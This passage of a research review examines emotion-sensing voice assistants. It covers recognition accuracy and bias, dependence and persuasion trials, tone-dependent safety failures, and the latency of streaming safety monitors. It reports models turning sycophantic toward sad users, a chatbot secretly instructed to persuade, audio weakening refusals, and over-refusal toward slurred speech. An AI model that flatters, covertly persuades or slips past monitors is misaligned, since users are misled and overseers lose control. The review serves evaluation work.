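Conflicts between words and voice are milder in ordinary speech. Jing and Laban estimated valence, arousal and dominance separately from the words and the voice of each clip, and scored the mismatch by the distance between the two estimates. For gpt-audio-1.5, an increase of one standard deviation in that score was associated with 15% to 25% higher odds of an error, depending on the dataset. If a model is wrong 40% of the time, a 20% increase in the odds raises its error rate to about 44%.

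This model does make some use of the voice. With the more detailed of two prompts, adding the sound raised its accuracy on the scripted sentences from 81% to 91%, but lowered its accuracy on dialogue from the television series *Friends* from 61% to 54%. Jing and Laban attribute the mismatch penalty to the difficulty of combining two signals that disagree. That explanation is less convincing for the opinion videos, where the penalty was just as large when the model only read the transcript. Two other model families showed no statistically clear penalty on either the dialogue or the videos.

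Much of this weakness probably comes from training rather than a limit on what models can learn. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), adding recordings of isolated spoken words to one audio model's training raised its keyword-spotting score by 76 points but lowered its emotion recognition from 35% to 21%. A short round of training on a set of emotional recordings 120 times smaller than the main training data then raised emotion recognition to 54% and lowered the keyword score by about six points. Developers who want an assistant to respond to tone can train for it, so results from older or open models are a poor guide to the best current products. None of these conflict tests included GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live.

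### Whose emotions models get wrong

An average score can hide large differences between groups. Suppose none of 1,000 callers is sad, and 50 of them have Parkinson's disease, which often makes speech quieter and more monotonous. If a recogniser labels 60% of those 50 callers "sad" and 4% of the rest, its overall false-alarm rate is 6.8%. A company that checks only the overall rate may find that acceptable.

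Models are likely to misread the emotions of some speakers. Juslin and Laukka found that slow, quiet and dull speech is typical of sadness, but illness or age can produce the same sound in someone who is content. Depression can also slow and flatten a voice for months, which would make it harder to tell a bad day from a normal one. Some autistic people use intonation that listeners misread, and a recogniser trained on those listeners' labels may repeat the mistake. An unfamiliar accent could cause similar errors. The size of these errors will depend on the system, so developers need to measure them for each group.

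Training data can make the problem worse. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that 26% of the speakers supplied about 80% of the Interspeech challenge data they examined, and that their model did worse when they gave it information about speakers' identities. Training it to predict gender as well as emotion raised its average CCC only from 0.659 to 0.661. These averages don't show whether the model made more errors for men or for women.

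*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models in 12 languages for neurons, the small units of a network, that respond selectively to particular emotions. The neurons identified in one language overlapped very little with those identified in another. Among the most selective neurons, 30% to 59% of the emotional response stayed the same across languages, depending on the model.

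A good score in English is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in Bengali or Amharic. But each language came from a different dataset, so some of the variation may be due to the recordings rather than the language. Some of what the models learn also carries over between languages. In most models, neurons chosen by pooling several languages also influenced emotion recognition in languages left out of the pool.

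### What better scores could settle

A system that names the right one of eight emotions 43% of the time, or scores arousal with a CCC of 0.68, is picking up something that listeners hear too, although some of what it picks up comes from the words. But machines can't yet reliably name emotions in everyday speech, because the best systems fail on most clips even when the test includes only those on which people agreed.

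Higher scores would not resolve the rest of the dispute, because even a macro-F1 of 1 would only mean matching the annotators' majority vote. The individual votes are also informative. When Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues trained their models on one label per clip instead of the full spread of votes, macro-F1 fell by 8% in relative terms. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested speech models on 35 datasets in 15 languages. Without special training, the models were worse than dedicated classifiers at choosing the single correct label, but their answers matched the spread of human opinion well.

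This suggests that "about six in ten listeners would call this voice sad" is a more defensible output than "this user is sad". A developer can check the first claim against data like these, but would need evidence from the user to check the second.

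## Whether emotional voices change what people think, do and depend on

Finding out how an assistant's voice affects listeners takes experiments on people, because a recogniser's test score doesn't measure this. Three effects are easily confused in these experiments. People may respond differently to a spoken reply than to a written one, to an expressive voice than to a flat one, and to a voice that adapts to their emotional state than to an equally expressive one that doesn't. Only the last effect, adaptation, requires the assistant to sense emotion, and the argument about manipulation depends heavily on it. Researchers have learned a good deal about persuasion in writing, less about persuasion in speech, and very little about adaptation.

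### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Emotional reliance is unhealthy emotional dependence on, or attachment to, an AI system. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of how often ChatGPT's replies avoid encouraging such reliance in ways that break the company's policies. The score rose from 0.507 for the August 2025 model to 0.976 for the October one. OpenAI built the test from cases that its models handled badly, so the low starting score doesn't show how the August model performed in ordinary conversations. Such scores, including those OpenAI reports for GPT-Live, measure the model's replies, not whether users become dependent.

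*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured effects on users. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished and met the inclusion criteria, so the results describe people who kept up a daily habit.

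Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence ("I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot") and problematic use, such as losing sleep or failing to cut down. People who spoke to ChatGPT had slightly better scores at the end of the month than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for time spent, starting scores, age and gender.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
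|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These differences are small, and participants chose how long to talk, so the last column isn't an experimental result. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but people having a bad month may also talk to ChatGPT more. The advantage of the voices shrank among heavier users. Longer daily use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use with the neutral voice than with text.

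Adjusting for time also leaves out one way a voice could do harm: it could keep people talking longer, which may make them more dependent. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, although the researchers had to estimate the time spent on text. If longer use does increase dependence, and if one standard deviation of daily use is three minutes (an assumption for illustration), the 1.8 minutes more that people spent with the engaging voice than with text would add about 0.06 to dependence. That would cancel roughly half of the engaging voice's 0.11 advantage.

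Another weakness is that the researchers took their starting measurements of dependence and problematic use after people had already used their assigned version for a week. Adjusting for those scores removes some of any effect the voice had in that week. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether any version was better than not using one. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised less, and the season could explain both changes.

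The trial doesn't isolate the effect of speech over text, because the model's words differed too. Fang and colleagues used an automated classifier, which labelled 47% of ChatGPT's messages as empathetic in the text group, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. ChatGPT missed a user's discomfort or need for space in 14% of messages with the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text. Fang and colleagues suggest this could partly be because voice mode cut people off before they finished a thought.

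The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of an expressive voice. For the engaging version, ChatGPT was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions when it felt right. For the neutral version, it was instructed to be formal and keep the same tone whatever the user's emotional state. The two versions therefore differed in expressiveness, adaptation and wording at once. Software rated the engaging voice as happier on average, but this doesn't establish that the voice followed anyone's mood. The two versions differed by only 0.04 points on the five-point dependence scale.

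One exploratory result concerns the sound of the voice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant in the voice groups a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Those given a voice of the opposite gender finished 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. Both differences are larger than any in the table, but the researchers examined many associations, and some will have arisen by chance.

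Participants who thought ChatGPT shared their emotions were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised and cared about their distress socialised more with other people. If these beliefs caused the outcomes, an assistant that says "that sounds hard" might be better for users than one that sounds upset itself. But participants reported their beliefs at the end of the study, so dependence may have shaped the beliefs instead.

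### The small group who talk about feelings

Average differences of a few hundredths of a point may still matter, because people use ChatGPT in different ways. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. They followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based speech model that ChatGPT offered at the time. Most signs appeared rarely or never in most of these users' conversations. In the top tenth of users they appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

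The team also received 4,076 survey responses from heavy voice users and a random sample of other voice users. A minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend, and their conversations showed more emotional signs. Heavy users were slightly more likely to say that a change to its voice or personality would distress them. Over three months, the signs decreased or stayed level for most heavy users and increased for a few. The data can't show whether the model or something in those people's lives caused the increase.

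A trial that compares averages could easily miss harm to such a small group. Suppose an expressive voice raised dependence by one point in 2% of users and had no effect on the rest. The average would rise by 0.02, less than any difference in the table above. The harm would affect only six or seven of the roughly 330 people in each voice group. In the four-week trial, the engaging voice with open-ended conversation was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users, so it would make sense to look for this harm there.

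When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the text conversations contained more emotional signs than the spoken ones. Phang and colleagues found the opposite in a separate sample of almost 400,000 conversations, where most of the signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But those users had chosen whether to speak or type, and people who want company may prefer to speak, so the difference may not be caused by speech itself.

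The same sample allows a rough check on whether a model that receives the user's tone draws out more emotion. At the time, ChatGPT still offered Standard Voice Mode, a cascaded system, alongside Advanced Voice Mode. Emotional signs were slightly more common in Standard Voice Mode. This may be because people were not yet used to Advanced Voice Mode, which was new, or because the two modes attracted different users. Still, if sensitivity to tone were the main reason people talk to a voice assistant about their feelings, emotional signs would probably have been more common in Advanced Voice Mode.

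### When the persuader speaks

Before GPT-4o's voice became widely available, OpenAI tested whether a spoken AI could change political opinions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, voiced by either the AI or a human. The AI's clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and its conversations 65% as much as the human conversations. A week later, the measured effect was 0.8% for the AI's conversations and −0.72% for its clips, so little or nothing remained.

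DT Next reported that OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as a low risk for persuasion and its text as marginally medium. OpenAI compared the text with professional articles and the voice with human speakers, so the ratings don't show that the model persuaded better in writing. The results are two years old and describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

A newer experiment with a speaking AI found clear shifts in opinion. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one of the two positions or none, and never told it to persuade. Opinions moved towards the model's assigned position, and moved further when it argued that feminism had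 not gone far enough. Even when the model had no assigned position, opinions moved towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

Frantzi and colleagues also examined whether the model persuaded people by being agreeable. Its flattery and avoidance of disagreement affected how people experienced the conversation but were not associated with how far their opinions moved. This is only limited evidence that arguments, rather than warmth, change minds, because the model was agreeable in nearly every conversation, which left few disagreeable ones for comparison, and the researchers judged agreeableness from transcripts, which omit tone of voice. A separate speech synthesiser read out GPT-4o's replies, so this was probably a cascaded system that could not adapt to how people sounded.

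The study had no group that read the same arguments, so it can't show whether speaking them helped. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes a little closer because it tested both writing and speech. In both, an AI persuader moved opinions more than control conversations did. However, the spoken group had only 24 people, who could also read the arguments in an on-screen transcript as they talked.

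### Why results from text may not carry over to speech

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people comes from typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which AI systems and people tried to change opinions on British policies. The AI systems beat ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, with a lead of 4.6 percentage points over the debaters. In a further test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

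The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It averaged 294 words per reply and began replying in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent hours practising against it. Checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the limited AI as more human-like, but it persuaded them less.

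Speech would reduce this advantage. At a typical speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply lasts nearly two minutes, and few people would listen to that without interrupting. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and conversations in the feminism study averaged about 1,300 words, including the participants' words. A human opponent would also gain from speaking, because the debaters typed only about 34 words a minute. An AI that speaks might therefore be less persuasive than one that writes, unless its voice makes up for the arguments it has no time to make.

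Previous research gives some reason to doubt that a voice would be more persuasive than text. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech to future work, but they cite recent large studies of political persuasion. In these studies, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. However, the listening study tested human listeners, and a voice might matter more when someone is deciding whether to stay on a call than when they are forming a view on policy.

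Much of the effect also wore off. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading matters less to a company making a sale, which only needs the customer to agree once.

### Hidden influence against open influence

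Companies could also try to influence users gradually without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The platform was mainly text-based but had an optional hands-free voice mode, and the main results combine text and voice conversations.

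The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the campaign shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the campaign may have had no effect on that question.

However, a company can reach far more people with hidden influence. A 1-point shift across all users has the same total effect as a 21-point shift among one user in 21. With ten million users, the company would need to draw about 480,000 of them into an open argument about basic income to match the hidden campaign. That may be hard, since few people choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. The open effect may also fade. If it shrank as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the 21 points would fall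 to about 3 after several months. A company could keep renewing a hidden effect, but the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that this one was building up.

Users of the altered chatbot were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. Hiding the campaign therefore cut the effect on suspicion to about a twelfth of the open conversation's, but it also cut the persuasive effect to about a tenth. The comparison is rough because one group rated the whole platform and the other a single chat. Users of the altered chatbot were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it, which would cost a company money.

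Velez and colleagues give two reasons for the small effect. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four users in ten never saw a mention. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. An earlier test on the same platform suggests how much the amount of discussion matters. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. Opinions in the two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations afterwards and by 0.10 three weeks later.

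Every caller to a cancellation line brings up cancelling, so a voice assistant there doesn't have to wait for the subject to arise. It also doesn't need to slip in extra arguments, because it can offer the same discount in the same words and change only how it sounds. The hidden campaign's 1 point may therefore be a poor guide to what such a voice could do. The open conversation's 21 points are no better a guide, because they came from arguments.

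Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could detect it by comparing replies to the same prompts. If the persuasion is in the tone, transcripts would show the same words for a hesitant caller and a confident one, so auditors would also have to compare recordings.

### A trial that would isolate adaptation

None of these studies isolates the effect of a voice that adapts to the listener's emotion. The four-week trial came closest but changed the model's wording and expressiveness at the same time. The other spoken experiments also used voices from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, so none of the results shows how the full-duplex GPT-Live affects its users.

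In a better trial, one text model would write every reply, working from the same instructions and only a transcript of the conversation. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive the replies in one of four ways.

| Group | How the reply arrives | What sets the tone of voice |
|---|---|---|
| Text | On screen, at speaking pace | No voice |
| Flat | Spoken | The same neutral style throughout |
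| Mismatched | Spoken expressively | Emotional signals recorded from another participant |
| Adaptive | Spoken expressively | The listener's own emotional signals |

The mismatched group is the important one. Its voice would soften and brighten as often as the adaptive voice, but at moments unrelated to how the listener sounds. With $Y$ as the average outcome in each group, the total difference between adaptive speech and text splits into the three effects:

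$$Y_{\text{adaptive}} - Y_{\text{text}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{flat}} - Y_{\text{text}})}_{\text{speech}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{mismatched}} - Y_{\text{flat}})}_{\text{expression}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{adaptive}} - Y_{\text{mismatched}})}_{\text{adaptation}}$$

A mismatched voice, such as a cheerful one speaking to someone upset, might put people off and so make adaptation look more powerful than it is. A fifth group that heard a steady, warm voice would show how much of the difference came from the mismatch.

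To test persuasion, researchers should have participants make a choice with real money, such as whether to keep a paid subscription. They could then explain how the voice had worked and let people change their minds. If many more people in the adaptive group than in the mismatched group reversed their decision, the adaptation had probably bypassed their judgement. To test dependence, the trial would need to run for months, include measurements from before anyone uses the assistant, and treat time spent using the assistant as an outcome, not as a variable to adjust for. Researchers should also recruit extra people who already use voice assistants heavily and offer support to anyone who becomes distressed.

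Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each. That is about 1,570 per group for an effect of 0.1, and about 13,600 for one as small as the hidden campaign's 0.034. Good measurements of people's starting views would reduce these numbers. A university could probably manage the smaller version, while a company with millions of users could run the larger one, if those users agreed to take part.

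The same trial could test whether adaptation still changes people's choices when the emotion readings are often wrong, as in the cancellation-line example. Researchers could add random errors to the readings for some people in the adaptive group, and ask everyone in the trial afterwards how they had felt.

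## Whether a speaker's tone changes how safely the model behaves

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in trouble, and much of this training uses written examples. A model that handles a written request well may respond differently when the user says the same words in an angry or sad voice.

### Why safety training may not carry over to speech

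As with the flat and the cheerful "I'm fine", the same words in a different voice give a speech model a different input. If $w$ stands for the words and $v$ for everything else in the recording, a speech model draws its reply $y$ from

$$p(y \mid w, v)$$

Training on text teaches the model to reply well to written words. This carries over to speech only if the model treats spoken words much like written ones, whatever the speaker's tone.

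A model might let a speaker's tone change a reply that should stay the same, for example by refusing a dangerous request from a calm person but helping an angry person who asks for the same thing. It might also ignore tone that should change its reply, as when someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car.

Few developers publish evidence on either problem. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 speech models in *RedVox* and found that only 11 had a documented safety evaluation. They then tested eight models on harmful requests and stereotyped statements that volunteers had recorded in their own voices. The three commercial models gave unsafe replies at most 3.1% of the time, while the worst open model, Voxtral, did so 21.9% of the time. Most of the open models also gave more harmful or borderline replies when the team attached silence or background noise to a written request,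 so adding audio seems to weaken these models' safeguards even when the words are identical.

Speech weakens some safeguards but not others. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but that Gemini 3 Pro disclosed credentials such as account numbers in 78% of spoken tests and 24% of written ones. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that one open model gave more toxic replies to audio and another to text. A good result in text, or for one kind of safeguard, is therefore weak evidence about speech or other kinds of safeguard.

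*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that how often models refused harmful requests also varied with the emotion in the speaker's voice. No single emotion was the worst for every model. For five of the ten models, all of them now old, moderate emotion was worse than either mild or strong emotion. A developer who tests only calm and furious voices could therefore miss a model's weakest point. A newer test, *RoleBreak* (2026), gave a role-playing speech model the same lines in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices. The model's safety score varied by 4.5 points and was highest for happy speech.

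### Requests that only the voice makes risky

*VoxSafeBench* has 22 tasks in English and Chinese. In about half of them, the words are harmless, and only the delivery, the speaker or the setting gives the model a reason to respond differently. For example, if an angry person asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, the model should calm things down before it answers. If a child asks about a power drill, it should refer the child to an adult. If someone raises a sensitive subject within earshot of other people, it should warn the speaker or put off the conversation.

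Wang and colleagues reminded every model that the voice and background might matter, without saying how. An AI judge counted the replies that named the cue and either gave a warning or declined to answer. For comparison, the team gave three text models the same requests with the cue written out, as in "The speaker is a child", and used the safest result.

| What the audio reveals | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen3-Omni (reasoning version) | Text models, cue written out |
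|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry speaker | 16% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
| Slurred speech | 76% | 3% | 26% | 100% |
| Child speaking | 40% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| Child in the background | 43% | 0% | 49% | 100% |
| Other people within earshot | 94% | 8% | 50% | 100% |

Anger produced the worst results. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on that task, responded appropriately only 20% of the time. The models tested are no longer the newest, and the test did not include GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live.

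A model could fail because it missed the cue, because it detected the cue but did not act on it, or because it would have given the same answer even with the cue in writing. To find out which, Wang and colleagues asked the models direct questions about the audio. The standard version of Qwen3-Omni recognised a child's voice 90% of the time, yet it responded appropriately to one only 0.5% of the time. They also gave two of the models the cue in writing. If $A$ is a model's score from audio, $T$ its score with the cue written out and $R$ the score of the text models, the shortfall splits into two parts:

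$$R - A = (T - A) + (R - T)$$

Gemini 3 Pro fell short by 53 points with a child's voice and by 72.5 points with an angry voice. Giving the cue in writing instead removed 45.5 points of the first shortfall but only 15.7 of the second. Teaching this model to act on what it detects in audio would therefore fix most of the problem with children's voices but little of the problem with angry ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned that they should calm an angry speaker. That may be right, but the best response to anger is debatable. Someone who is furious with a wobbly shelf and asks how to use a drill may need only the instructions. The judge also gave no credit to replies that did not name the cue, so a model that tactfully slowed the conversation down without saying "you sound angry" could lose marks. About 24% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies to angry speakers neither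 answered directly nor earned credit, and some of these may have been sensible.

Most of the voices were synthetic, but this probably doesn't explain the results. When three adults recorded the same scripts, the average score for anger rose only from 5.5% to 8.5%.

### A distressed person who speaks instead of typing

An assistant may give less help when it hears a distressed voice than when it reads a typed message, although supporters of emotion sensing argue that a text-only assistant will miss distress. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, compared voice and text using the story of someone who had hurt their head in a quarrel. Ten people recorded the story in an upset voice, and the researchers presented it 30 times to each of four assistants, by voice and in writing.

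All four assistants advised the user to get medical care in all 30 written tests. By voice, Claude and Gemini each did so 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10 times. Spoken input alone doesn't seem to explain the drop. Audio models from Google, OpenAI and xAI gave the advice every time when the researchers sent them the recordings through the developer interfaces. The consumer products use different models, though, so the comparison is imperfect.

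Short replies may be part of the explanation. Gemini's typical reply was 404 words in writing and 44 by voice. Lee and colleagues argue that length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT's typical reply was about as long by voice as in writing. But GPT's spoken replies that left out the advice had a median of only 26 words, so averages may hide the effect of length. A short reply can still include the advice, as Google's audio model did in about 45 words.

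The test covered only the first reply. GPT asked about the user's condition or safety in 15 of its spoken replies but only 4 of its written ones, so it might have given the advice in its next reply. That delay would be reasonable if the injured person continued the conversation. All the recordings were also emotional, so the study can't show whether a calm speaker would have received better advice.

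### Models that stay steady because they miss the emotion

A model that behaves the same way whatever the speaker's tone may be robust, or it may not have registered the tone. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. They gave eight models 353 tasks, including science and mathematics questions, in a neutral and a mildly frustrated synthetic voice. For seven models, the frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy.

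But the models rarely recognised the frustration. When the wording was neutral, they labelled the frustrated voice "frustrated" in at most 3.1% of clips. Human listeners, who heard shorter excerpts of both voices, classified 65% correctly. Linear probes of two open models told the voices apart 67% and 69% of the time in the audio encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 61% and 54% by the point where the models produced an answer.

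These models' steadiness is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave if they detected frustration in a speaker's tone. Luo and colleagues warn that training models to pay more attention to tone could let emotion affect their answers. However, the models often recognised frustration in the *wording* and their accuracy still barely changed, which gives some reason to think a model can notice a user's frustration and continue to answer well.

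The eighth model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, was 7.7 points more accurate with the frustrated voice, although it almost never identified the voice as frustrated. Asking a model to identify a speaker's emotion is therefore not enough to rule out an effect of tone.

### Too agreeable with someone who is sad

A model that does register sadness may instead be sycophantic, agreeing with the user when it should correct them. The best-known evidence comes from a University of Oxford study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on factual questions.

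The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall gap between the warm and original models was 7.4 points, and it widened to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

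The warm models' error rate was also 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief. To check whether extra training alone caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these were mostly at least as accurate as the originals. The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the problem. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training can weaken refusals too, so the effect may depend on how developers train the model.

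Ordinary models also soften their judgements for unhappy users. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models on posts in which people described a conflict and their own part in it. The models often judged that the narrator had acted wrongly when they treated the post as someone else's story, but withheld between 28% and 46% of those criticisms when the same post came from the user. When told that the user had recently felt lonely or distressed, most models withheld more, often by avoiding any judgement.

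Both studies used text. Their results may still apply fairly directly to an assistant that labels emotion explicitly, because it can pass the language model a written note that the user sounds sad, much like the descriptions Li and colleagues used. The effect on a model that senses emotion implicitly is harder to predict.

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a speaker's emotional tone makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief. It introduces a benchmark of 4,319 audio questions that measures how easily a user can talk a model out of a correct answer, but it varies background noise and speaking speed, not emotion. A direct test would have speakers state the same false belief in a sad and a neutral voice, then compare how often the model agrees. It should also check whether the model noticed the sadness, because a model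 that missed it could pass without having resisted any emotional influence.

That check matters because better emotion recognition could make the assistant less reliable for the people it was meant to help. In the Oxford study, sadness added about 4.5 percentage points to the warm models' extra errors. For a rough estimate, suppose a sad voice has the same effect as written sadness, but only when the model notices it. If a warm model notices 3% of sad callers, its error rate across all sad callers would rise by about 0.1 points. If better training raised recognition to 65%, the increase would be about 2.9 points.

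### Training on matched pairs

One remedy is to train on pairs of recordings with the same words but different tones. *ParaS2S* (2025) reports that most current speech models give similar replies to both recordings. It used contrasting pairs and an automatic judge to reward replies that suited the speaker's tone, which improved results by more than 10% over training on example replies alone.

The difficulty is deciding which replies *should* differ. If a user sadly says that they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they have read that it is useless, the assistant can be gentler than usual, but the facts about the medicine are the same. Developers could separate the substance of a reply, $c$, from its manner and penalise differences in substance between two tones $v_1$ and $v_2$:

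$$\text{penalty} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(c \mid w, v_1)\,\|\,p(c \mid w, v_2)\big)$$

The penalty is zero when tone has no effect on the substance of the response, and the model can still change its wording, pace or voice. It would suit factual questions, requests that the model should always refuse, and assessments of people. In one *VoxSafeBench* task, a calm and an emotional voice read the same script, and the model had to choose the more competent speaker. For the same audio, Gemini 3 Pro's choices leaned towards the stereotype when the question was in English and against it when the question was in Chinese.

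The same penalty would be harmful when a child asks about a power drill, because the substance of the answer should change. Somebody therefore has to decide which pairs the penalty should apply to, and some are hard to judge. Slurred speech, for example, can result from drunkenness, a stroke or cerebral palsy. A model trained to withhold driving instructions from everyone who slurs would deny ordinary help to people with speech disabilities. Asking a question first would be less harmful than refusing, though people who have to answer it every day may still find it insulting.

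Other remedies target excessive agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang pair disagreeable user messages with warm, de-escalating replies, which might also help with the angry speakers in *VoxSafeBench*. Yao and colleagues found that further training made audio models less likely to give up correct answers under pressure. They also measured whether models accept valid corrections, which is important because a model that never changed its answers would resist misleading users but also reject valid corrections.

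Tests of tone need a similar check. The scores for angry speakers in *VoxSafeBench* reward a model for reacting to anger, so a model that told every caller they sounded angry could do very well. Scoring matched pairs would prevent this, by giving credit only when the model reacts to the angry version *and* answers the neutral one normally. If a model reacts to a share $h$ of angry recordings and wrongly reacts to a share $f$ of neutral ones, and the two kinds of error are independent, its score is

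$$h(1 - f)$$

A model that reacts to every speaker would score zero. One that catches 90% of angry speakers but warns 30% of neutral ones would score 63%. Developers should calculate this score separately for each group of speakers, as with emotion recognisers.

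## Whether monitoring can keep up with live speech

Training doesn't remove every bad reply, so companies also run automated checks, called streaming monitors, on conversations as they happen. In a written chat, a monitor can hold a reply back until it has checked the whole text, or delete it from the screen shortly after it appears. A voice assistant that answers in a third of a second leaves the monitor very little time. A monitor that works from a transcript also can't detect tone of voice.

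### Seven words before the cut

At a typical 150 words a minute, an assistant speaks 2.5 words a second. Suppose a monitor checks its speech in two-second segments and takes 0.8 seconds to check each one, while the audio plays to the user without delay. By the time the monitor has a result, the user has heard all five words in the segment and two more from the next.

That makes seven words if the harmful phrase starts at the beginning of a segment. A harmful word at the very end of a segment still has two more words after it before the assistant can stop. If the company delays the audio, fewer words get through:

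$$\text{words heard} = r \times \max(0,\; L + c - d)$$

Here $r$ is the speaking rate in words per second, $L$ the length of a segment, $c$ the time a check takes and $d$ the delay. The table adds each delay to 0.32 seconds, the average response time OpenAI reported for GPT-4o.

| Delay added to the audio | Words heard before the cut | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.32 s |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 0.72 s |
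| 1 s | 4.5 | 1.32 s |
| 2 s | 2 | 2.32 s |
| 2.8 s | 0 | 3.12 s |

Holding back every word until a monitor has checked it would make the assistant slower than the original ChatGPT Voice was with GPT-3.5. Radio stations accept a delay of several seconds so they can screen live calls, but their listeners aren't in conversation with the presenter. The delay would be worst for a full-duplex assistant, whose "mhmm" would arrive nearly three seconds late, probably in the middle of the user's next sentence.

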